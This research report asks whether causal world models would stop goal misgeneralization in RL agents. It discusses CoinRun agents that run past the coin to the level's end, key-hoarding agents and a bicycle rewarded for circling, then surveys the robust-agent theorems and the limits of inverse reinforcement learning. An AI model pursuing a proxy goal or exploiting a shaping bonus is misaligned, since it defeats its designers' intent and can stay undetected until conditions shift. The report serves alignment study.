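# Whether causal representations would prevent goal misgeneralization in AI agents

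## Proxy goals and causal models: the background

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI agent trained on a correct reward keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the monsters but ran to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin.

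The reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. Getting the coin was the intended goal, the one the designers wanted the agent to pursue both inside and outside the training levels. Getting to the end was a proxy goal, a different goal that earned the same reward in training because reaching the end also meant getting the coin. One hope for avoiding such mistakes is that an agent that represented the world as causes and effects might recognize that the coin caused the reward and the end wall was only beside it, and so go for the coin.

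### The CoinRun, maze and key experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations of the failure. An earlier version of the paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the experiments but calls the failure "objective robustness failure". Each agent was a neural network that chose actions from the screen's pixels, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network to make actions that led to reward more likely. The games came from Procgen, a benchmark that generates its levels with an algorithm. Unless they state otherwise, Koch and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The variety matters because an agent that has seen only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of button presses and would flounder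 in a new level.

In CoinRun, the trained agent generally ignored a coin in a random position, though it sometimes ran into one by accident. These accidents are common enough that counting coins alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, a paper from the company Aligned AI, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small gap may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one of their levels, the agent jumps up and down against the right wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it.

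Koch and colleagues also tested how easily a more varied training set removes the problem. They trained separate agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, then tested every agent with the coin always in a random place. They counted how often agents died or got stuck, and how often they reached the end without the coin. Agents ran past the coin less often as the share of random coins rose, and even a small share seems to have a large effect. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the work, adamShimi took the plotted results to mean that randomizing the coin's place in 2% of levels cut the failures to a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often.

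A couple of percent is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small grid worlds on the same pattern and varied the share of levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. They read the CoinRun result as showing that 2% prevents the failure. In two of their own tasks, however, ordinary training went wrong until the share reached about 10%, while in the third about 1% sufficed. Rare levels can fail to correct an agent because they have little effect on its average reward. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1 and the two goals diverge in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α ≤ ε, it may produce that agent.

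Koch and colleagues used two mazes to test different ways an agent can confuse its goal with something else. In the first, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was then placed at random, the agent still went to the corner. Koch and colleagues suspected that the agents in CoinRun and this maze failed for the same reason, that a policy such as "move right" is simpler than one that looks for an object. So they built a second maze in which position was no help. The agent learned to reach a yellow gem placed at random, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. This would be the wrong choice if the designers wanted it to collect gems, but the training levels gave it no reason to prefer gems over yellow things.

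In the last experiment, an agent in a maze collects keys, uses up one key on each chest it opens, and earns reward only for opening chests. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. In test mazes, which held twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

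The CoinRun network had two outputs, one that chose the action and one that estimated future reward. Since the estimate did not choose the actions, it could in principle have tracked the coin even when the agent headed for the end wall. jbkjr and Langosco followed the estimate through a run with the coin moved. It rose far more when the agent was about to reach the wall than when the coin came into view. This is a single run, but it suggests that the estimate also depended more on the wall than on the coin.

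### What counts as goal misgeneralization

In this report, a distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent is trained in and those it meets later. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent stays competent after such a shift but pursues a proxy goal, even though its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds to the earlier definition the requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. This version also applies outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask the user for. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering.

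Loss of competence is a separate failure from goal misgeneralization, and one agent that Shah and colleagues studied showed both. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training it had a partner that always took the right route, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that took a wrong route, it steered skilfully around the obstacles, followed the partner from sphere to sphere and collected one penalty after another. The second outcome earned far less reward, since an agent that does nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction in their conference slides, where a change in the picture's contrast illustrates loss of competence.

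A badly specified reward also differs from goal misgeneralization. Designers may write a reward by hand or fit it to human preferences, and either way it can reward the wrong behaviour. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned a high reward for behaviour nobody wanted. The actual agent ran past the coin and earned a low reward. Koch and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two failures, since an agent that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it, while an agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on a correct reward.

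Koch and colleagues define what an agent "pursues" using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict what it does. This leaves open whether the network stores the goal anywhere. In the later version, Langosco and colleagues try to make this definition precise by comparing the probability of an agent's path if the agent is goal-directed with its probability if the agent is a "device". For a grid world, they calculate the first probability by averaging over agents that head for one square or another with occasional random steps, and the second by averaging over simple rules that select an action based on the kind of cell in front of the agent.

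### Causal models, seeing and doing

The difference between the coin and the wall is easy to feel and harder to state. A causal model states it. Such a model consists of variables and mechanisms, where a mechanism is a rule that fixes the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes, possibly with some chance involved. In a drawing of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. CoinRun without its monsters needs only a few variables:

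```
end wall  <-  level length  ->  coin  ->  reward  <-  agent position
```

The level generator chooses a length and places the end wall and the coin accordingly. The reward depends on whether the agent's final position matches the coin's. For simplicity, coins that the agent hits on the way do not count. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is the mechanism that determines its position. Since the policy takes the screen as input, a complete diagram would also have arrows from the wall and the coin to the agent's position.

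| Variable | Mechanism in training | Mechanism after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Level length, L | random draw | unchanged |
| End wall, W | W = L | unchanged |
| Coin, C | C = L | random place in the level |
| Agent position, A | the learned policy | unchanged |
| Reward, R | 1 if A = C, otherwise 0 | unchanged |

Somebody who only watches training levels will find that an agent at the wall always has the reward. In symbols, P(R = 1 | A = W) = 1, the probability of reward given that one sees the agent at the wall. This is true, and it says nothing about what would happen if somebody rearranged the level. For that one needs an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they are. The usual notation is do(C = c). Suppose someone lifts the coin and puts it in the middle:

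P(R = 1 | A = W, do(C = middle)) = 0

P(R = 1 | A = C, do(C = middle)) = 1

Moving the wall instead, do(W = w), does not move the coin, because no arrow leads from the wall to the coin. The reward stays with the coin, so the wall is a spurious feature, one that is correlated with reward in the training data but does not cause it.

The graph also shows why this association is fragile. For an agent that always runs to the wall, the chance of reward is the chance that the coin is at the wall. That chance is 1 in ordinary training and about 0.98 if 2% of levels have a random coin, but it drops sharply once every coin is random. The link between wall and reward resulted from how the generator placed coins, so it disappears when that placement rule is removed, while the rule "reward if the agent is at the coin" still holds.

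More generally, the model splits the joint probability of everything into one factor per mechanism:

P(L, W, C, A, R) = P(L) · P(W | L) · P(C | L) · P(A | W, C) · P(R | A, C)

The shift in CoinRun changes only the coin placement rule, P(C | L). A learner that had stored the factors separately would need to relearn only that one, whereas a learner that had stored "wall means reward" would have mixed the placement rule into its representation of reward. The hope that causal knowledge carries over to new situations assumes that real shifts are like this one, with mechanisms independent enough that one can change while the others stay the same. That is an assumption about the world, and a shift that changed the reward rule itself would also invalidate the knowledge that remained correct in CoinRun.

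An agent in CoinRun receives coloured pixels rather than a list of five variables, and no single pixel is the coin. Causal representation learning tries to recover, from raw input such as pixels or text, an internal description whose parts correspond to causal variables and the mechanisms between them. For CoinRun, a network might turn each frame into a short list of numbers, with one for the position of the coin and another for the wall. Moving the coin in the picture should then change the coin's number but not the wall's. Ordinary training does little to separate the two, because in levels where the coin is always at the wall, a single number for both predicts the reward just as well.

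### Three things "causal" can mean for an agent

Koch and colleagues themselves suggested that representations which stay invariant across sufficiently diverse environments could help an agent learn the true causes of its reward. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI safety through causal models, claim more broadly that an agent can generalize robustly to a changed environment much more easily if it has a causal model of that environment. They may well be right, but this may not solve goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent did generalize robustly in one sense, since it could reach the end of levels it had never seen, but it had learned the wrong goal.

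"The agent is causal" can be a claim about the agent's perception, its predictions or its goal. The claim about perception is that the agent's internal description has distinct parts for the coin, the wall and its own position. The claim about prediction is that its world model, meaning whatever in the agent predicts the effects of its actions, correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Such a model would predict that reaching the wall earns nothing once the coin has moved. The claim about the goal is that the agent pursues the coin, which causes the reward, and not the wall, which only accompanied the reward.

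The definitions do not imply that an agent that perceives and predicts correctly will pursue the intended goal. An agent could see the coin as a separate object, correctly predict that running past it will earn nothing, and still run past it. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues comes fairly close to this, because it received its past reward as part of its input but kept following the wrong partner as the penalties accumulated. It is unknown whether the agent had a correct model of what caused the penalties, so the case shows only that information about reward does not by itself redirect an agent.

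The CoinRun agent is weaker evidence against the causal proposal than it may seem, because it probably lacked causal perception. jbkjr and Langosco examined features inside a CoinRun network. On ordinary levels, one feature appeared to detect coins. When the coin was placed randomly, coins showed up in several features, some of which also included buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature seemed to pick out the coin regardless of its surroundings. They called the result inconclusive, and Jacob Hilton noted in a comment that their test levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the training levels. Still, if the network had no separate variable for the coin, its failure doesn't show how an agent with one would behave.

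Keys and chests raise a different problem. Keys are a cause of reward, not a spurious feature, because picking up a key lets the agent open a chest, and opening the chest produces the reward. An agent could therefore pursue a real cause of reward and still hoard keys. For the proposal to work, the agent has to learn to pursue the particular cause its designers intended. The question is whether perceiving the world in causal variables, and predicting it with a causal world model, would make the agent learn that goal.

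## What robust behaviour requires of an agent's world model

One version of the causal proposal applies causal representation learning only to human preferences. The agent would learn a model of the variables and mechanisms behind what people want and use it to choose actions, while the rest of the system would remain an ordinary neural network. Representing the whole world in explicit causal variables looks impractical, and preferences are what designers most need the agent to get right.

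Such a model might help against goal misgeneralization in three ways. An agent that knows which features always occur together could ask people for demonstrations in situations that separate them, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle. The model could also represent the agent's uncertainty, using unobserved variables for whatever the data leave open, such as whether people care about the coin or the wall. Finally, the agent could apply its knowledge of unchanged mechanisms to new situations.

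Training on better data and representing uncertainty do not strictly require a causal model. Adding a few levels with randomly placed coins helped an ordinary network in CoinRun, and a learner can keep several hypotheses about its goal without knowing any causal mechanisms. The argument from transfer depends much more on causal structure.

The proposal has serious limits even when interpreted charitably. Causal representation learning is immature and may require too many resources to compete with standard deep learning. Finding causes is hard even when someone supplies the variables, and no method can separate features that are perfectly correlated in its data. An agent could also model human preferences accurately but fail to pursue them, so its designers would still need a way to make it pursue them. The same techniques might improve AI systems' capabilities more than their safety. A simple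 first test would be a small grid world in which the agent can observe everything except human preferences.

### Regret, local interventions and the decision diagram

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the argument from transfer mathematical support. It proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained. Researchers already knew that a causal model is sufficient for finding good policies after a known shift, but not that it is necessary.

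Richens and Everitt describe a task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal model with two special variables, a decision D and a utility U. The remaining variables make up the environment. The agent sets D and tries to maximize U, a number that depends on D and some of the environment variables. Arrows into D come from whatever the agent observes before deciding. A variable is an ancestor of U if a path of arrows leads from it to U.

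An agent's regret, δ, is the average utility it loses by not following the best policy:

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

The shifts are local interventions, each of which changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Such a rule may fix the variable at one value, move an object three squares to the left or swap "yes" and "no". Richens and Everitt exclude rules that depend on other variables because some of these make sense only if you already know which variables cause which. They include mixtures, in which the local intervention is chosen at random. For example, putting the coin in a random place is a mixture of the interventions do(C = c), one for each place c.

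### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

By Theorem 1, if an agent is optimal after every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, its policies determine the causal graph over the ancestors of the utility and their joint probability distribution. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average. An observer can recover the graph and distribution by describing interventions to the agent and recording the policy it chooses for each, without looking inside the agent.

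*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, illustrates the method with a two-variable numerical example, retold here with a pump. An agent bets on whether the pump is running and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if not. A device on a panel, B, is either on or off. The pump runs 70% of the time when B is on and 10% of the time when B is off. These figures fit either a faulty switch that controls the pump or a faulty light that reports on it. The agent sees neither the pump nor the panel, but the observer tells it about any intervention.

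Suppose B is a switch, and the observer says that someone has set it to "on". The pump now runs with probability 0.7, so an optimal agent bets "running". If someone forces the pump to stop instead, the agent bets "stopped". The observer then describes mixtures, in which someone sets B to "on" with probability q and otherwise forces the pump to stop. The two bets have these average utilities:

```
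bet "running":   0.7q
bet "stopped":   0.3q + (1 - q)  =  1 - 0.7q
```

They are equal at q = 5/7. Below that value the agent bets "stopped", and above it "running". An observer who does not know the probability p that the pump runs can try many random values of q to find where the agent's bet flips. The flip comes where pq = 1 − pq, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

The observer repeats this with B set to "off". If the agent's first bet is "stopped", the mixture has to include forcing the pump to run. Assuming that B is normally on half the time, the results would be:

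| Intervention on B | If B is a switch | If B is a light |
|---|---|---|
| Set to "on" | flip at 5/7; pump runs with probability 0.7 | flip at 5/6; pump runs with probability 0.4 |
| Set to "off" | flip at 5/9; pump runs with probability 0.1 | flip at 5/6; pump runs with probability 0.4 |

Tampering with the light does not affect the pump, so the light's column has the same entry twice. A log of the pump and the panel would look the same in both cases, but we can infer the direction of causation from the agent's bets.

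For larger graphs, the procedure starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards, as the forum post *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* describes. At each variable, the observer fixes every variable off the path to the utility, then changes these one at a time. If changing one of them alters the probabilities of the variable being examined, it is a direct cause of that variable. The observer uses the probabilities found at each stage to solve for those one step further back.

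### Near-optimal agents and new utilities

No real agent is optimal under every shift. Theorem 2 covers agents whose regret is at most δ after each mixture of interventions. Their policies determine an approximate causal model, and the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the pump example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.07 could switch bets anywhere between q = 0.66 and q = 0.76, so the observer would put the probability that the pump runs between 0.65 and 0.75. Errors of this size can hide weak causal links, so the recovered graph may omit them. Richens and Everitt also used the method to recover causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables.

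The approximate theorem may need more assumptions than are stated. According to *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, the proof also assumes that near-optimal policies almost never involve chance, that the regret bound holds for each observation the agent might make and not just on average, and that the agent's flip points are shifted versions of the optimal ones. A near-optimal agent could instead switch back and forth several times near the true flip point. These gaps do not affect Theorem 1.

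Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that the true causal model is enough to find an optimal policy after any intervention, including interventions that depend on other variables, and for any utility defined over the model's variables. If the model has small errors, regret grows in proportion to them. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might explain how narrow training can produce general competence, since a model learned for one task would be useful for others. But the same model would be just as useful for pursuing a proxy goal as for pursuing the intended one.

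Theorems 1 and 2 also limit what training can achieve. An algorithm can learn a policy that works after all these shifts only from data that is sufficient to identify the causal model. The ordinary log of the pump and panel is not sufficient, so no algorithm could guarantee good bets from it without further assumptions. Watching the panel while someone starts and stops the pump could show whether it has a light or a switch, because only a light would respond.

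### How much the theorems assume

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility. This assumption suits prediction and classification but excludes CoinRun, where the reward depends on where the agent moves. They expected their result to hold without it, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that it does.

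In the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan describe an AI that controls a sprinkler and gets utility for wet grass, minus a penalty for using the sprinkler. An observer must already know how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and can then learn from the agent's choices how likely rain is in each month. This also requires the agent to be optimal.

The theorems require a fixed utility that the observer knows. The pump calculation worked only because a correct bet was worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The theorems therefore show how to recover an agent's world model from its behaviour and its goal, but in goal misgeneralization the designers are wrong about the goal. The best policy also has to depend on the environment, since an agent that could always make the same bet would not need to know anything about the environment.

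The agent must cope with every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, even when some of its usual observations are hidden. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge, but less. Their analysis requires the list of variables to include all common causes, and it does not cover shifts that add new variables or change which cases are selected.

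The theorems also assume that the agent is told exactly which intervention has occurred. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural, because real agents have to detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection, arguing that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much knowledge. They are right about what knowledge is necessary, but an agent that has to work out what changed also needs a way to infer the change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one, in which the planner treats possible shifts as interventions on a causal model and updates its beliefs about the current state and the shift together.

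*summary of robust agents learn causal world model* raises a more important objection, which is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. It shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent consults a separate internal model. The result still concerns world models, since these may be implicit in a policy, but it gives weaker support for causal representations. Richens and Everitt take it to justify causal representation learning, but a network could act correctly under every shift without any distinct internal part that represents the coin or the wall.

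### Agents that can reach many goals

CoinRun and most other tasks for agents involve long sequences of actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

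To find the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, the observer gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try the action many times in the same state. One succeeds if the transition occurs at most k times, the other if it occurs more than k times, and the agent's very first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. As k increases, the point at which its choice changes reveals roughly how often the transition occurs. The error in the estimate of P is at most

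√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the bound is about 0.05. It shrinks as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But an agent that only pursues goals for the next step can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which are rarely competent at everything.

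An agent of this kind may still lack the causal knowledge that matters in CoinRun. Its policy shows how each action changes the state, but not how variables at the same moment affect each other. If the state consists of X and Y, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. An agent could therefore know where each jump will take it without knowing whether moving the wall would also move the coin. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

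Two papers from 2026 weaken the theorem's assumptions. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. For random policies, the failure rate δ must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would have at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

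Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of test goals. The proof treats each choice as a bet. If the likelier outcome has probability ½ + m, and the agent bets on the other outcome with probability w, its regret as a fraction of the best possible success rate is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

When the likelier outcome has a probability of 0.8, a regret of 0.03 means the agent makes the wrong bet only 4% of the time. When the odds are nearly even, wrong bets add almost no regret, so low regret is weak evidence of what the agent knows.

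Hidden states make recovery harder. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments that have different probabilities but in which an optimal agent makes the same even-money bets everywhere. An even-money bet shows only whether an outcome is more likely than not. An observer can recover the probability itself by offering the agent choices between a bet on the outcome and lotteries with various known chances of winning.

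Nayebi also explains that if choosing an action counts as an intervention, the agent's policy reveals approximately what each action would do. It does not in general reveal causal relations between variables at the same moment, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in a past case. Suppose a hidden fair coin flip gives 0 or 1. In one environment, the next state equals the flip whichever action the agent takes. In another, the next state equals the flip under action 0 and is reversed under action 1. Each action leads to each state half the time in both environments. But if the agent took action 0 and reached state 1, action 1 would have led to state 1 in the first environment and state 0 in the second.

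Nayebi concludes that, in general, performance requires an agent to draw only the distinctions that its goals test. An agent can succeed in ordinary CoinRun levels without distinguishing the coin from the wall, so its success there is no evidence that it knows the difference. Richens and Everitt's results give good reason to think that an agent will need to know what determines the coin's location if it is to reach the coin under every rearrangement of the level, including when the coin is out of sight. Robust competence at the intended goal requires causal knowledge, whether the agent gets it from a special architecture or from ordinary training on sufficiently varied situations.

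## Why a correct world model leaves the goal open

An agent could know exactly how CoinRun levels work and still have no reason to prefer the coin to the wall. A short calculation shows why. Let C be the coin's column, W the end wall's column and A the column where the agent stops, and compare two reward rules:

```
R  = 1 if A = C, otherwise 0     (intended goal)
R' = 1 if A = W, otherwise 0     (proxy goal)
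```

In ordinary training, C = W in every level. R and R' then have the same value in every run, whatever the agent does, so for every policy

E[R | policy] = E[R' | policy]

R and R' give the same individual rewards as well as the same averages, so a learning algorithm will make the same adjustments to the network with either one. More levels of the same kind will not change this.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent starts training with an exact causal model of the levels. It knows that moving the coin would leave the wall in place, and it can work out that R and R' would then differ. But every reward it receives fits both rules, so it cannot tell which one the designers wrote. Even if the model also included the true reward rule, training would give the agent no reason to stop aiming for the wall, because a wall-seeking policy already earns the highest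 possible reward.

### The size of the training signal

Suppose the wall is in column 10 and the coin is placed at random in one of the ten columns. A competent coin-seeker always gets a reward of 1, but a competent wall-seeker gets it only when the coin is in column 10, so the wall-seeker's average reward is 0.1. If only a share e of training levels have a random coin, the wall-seeker gets 0.9 less reward on average than the coin-seeker in those levels and the same reward in the rest.

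| Levels | Coin-seeker | Wall-seeker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the wall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin always random | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share e random | 1 | 1 − 0.9e | 0.9e |
| 2% random (e = 0.02) | 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

With e = 0.02, a wall-seeker misses the reward in about 18 levels out of 1,000. If it also dies in 5% of levels, it would gain about as much by dying in only 3.2% as by seeking the reward instead of the wall. Training that stops within 0.018 of the best average may therefore stop at a wall-seeker. Whether it does depends on other influences, such as which behaviour is easier for the network to learn.

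This example follows a general argument about rare levels by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Such levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. They propose judging a policy by its regret on the worst possible mix of levels. By that measure, the wall-seeker's regret is 1 however rare the random coins are, because a single level with the coin away from the wall is enough to produce that regret. The remedy assumes that designers can produce such levels and that the reward is correct in them, but it does not require a causal representation.

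### A robust agent with the wrong goal

The theorems on robust agents do not rule out a wall-seeker, because Richens and Everitt take the utility as given. If the utility is R', an agent that reaches the wall after every rearrangement of the level has zero regret, so it meets the theorems' standard of robustness. It must know what determines the wall's position, but it need not have learned how the generator places coins, because it can ignore the coin.

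An agent that is robust with respect to R would go to the coin. But to show that training had produced such an agent, designers would need evidence from levels where R and R' differ, and rewards from those levels could have taught an ordinary network to prefer the coin. The converse theorem doesn't help either, because an agent can use a correct causal model to pursue any utility. Two agents could have the same model and still head for different columns.

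### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward from the behaviour of someone who performs well under it. Results in this field show limits on what an agent can learn about its designers' goal from demonstrations, and on what designers can learn about an agent's goal by watching it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, a problem they call degeneracy. Let R now be a list with one reward for each state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

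(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward from that state onwards. The inequality therefore requires that the policy's next state be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action. Setting every reward to zero always satisfies it, because every policy is then optimal.

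Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same. One can multiply the reward by a positive number. One can also pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s':

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

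The agent gains the potential of each state as reward on arrival and loses it on leaving. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Any other change to the reward may alter the best policy, and ruling this out requires knowing more about the environment.

In slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) shows what can happen when a bonus for progress is not taken back after the progress is undone. A bicycle receives 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that shuttles back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. If 3 is also subtracted for each backward move, the round trip loses 2 and the best policy is again to ride to the goal. Klassen quotes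 a report of a real case from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for moving away.

Whether the goal is the coin or the wall is a different kind of ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which a new environment can remove. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are representationally ambiguous because they differ only in their units and zero point, and they lead to the same behaviour in every environment Amin and Singh consider.

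Their example of experimental ambiguity is a person in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a square x. The person may find only x rewarding, or may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Moving the maze's walls can show which is true. In one layout, the person goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how the two rewards compare.

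An experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can find the rewards of d states to within ε, apart from units and zero point, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). The first environments offer choices between pairs of states, and each environment halves the list of candidates for the best state. A similar procedure finds the worst. Later environments let the person stay in a state or take a gamble between the best and worst states, and varying the odds shows what each state is worth. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, this takes about 20 environments. Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, and they also give a method for choosing from a limited set of environments.

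Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that does not choose its tasks. A person checks the agent's plan for each task and demonstrates the right behaviour if the plan's loss exceeds a tolerance ε. The agent may never identify the person's reward, because the tasks may never depend on some part of it. But if the reward has d components, the number of plans that need correction is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε). An agent that seeks the wall instead of the coin could go uncorrected for years if the coin stayed at the wall, and then make a mistake when the coin moved. The bound limits the number of such mistakes but not the harm each one does, and it requires a person who notices them.

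### Ambiguities that matter after a shift

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward is harmless. It is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use. The ambiguity between R and R' is therefore harmless if the agent will only ever play levels with the coin at the wall, but not if the coin can be elsewhere.

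Random outcomes can also leave the goal open. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for both outcomes have the same average as 10 for X and −8 for Y, so the two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to X, the first gives 1 and the second gives 10. If it always leads to Y, they give 1 and −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that when data can't distinguish between such reward functions, the learned reward can make any behaviour optimal wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The result applies only to rewards that depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

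| What the data leave open | Example | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Units and zero point | dollars or cents | harmless in tasks that never end |
| Potential-based shaping | a bonus for progress, repaid on retreat | harmless if computed from the agent's actual moves |
| How an average divides among chance outcomes | 1 and 1, or 10 and −8 | harmful if the odds change |
| Reward in situations that never arise in training | coin or wall | harmful if those situations arise |

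Human feedback can remove the last ambiguity only if people see behaviour in situations where the possible goals differ. Skalse and colleagues model people who choose the better of two runs but make more mistakes when the runs are close in value. In this model, even unlimited comparisons of complete runs leave the reward unconstrained in states that no run can reach. People who only compare runs from ordinary CoinRun levels would therefore never show whether they care about the coin or the wall. Short clips can start from any state, including one where the coin is in the middle of the level. Unlimited comparisons of such clips determine the reward for everything that can happen from those states.

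*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the environments in which to request demonstrations. It builds on earlier proofs that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward that transfers. Its algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would add the most information. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

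The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If two of these features, "at the coin" and "at the wall", coincide in every available environment, their separate weights cannot be determined from any number of demonstrations. For other environments, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

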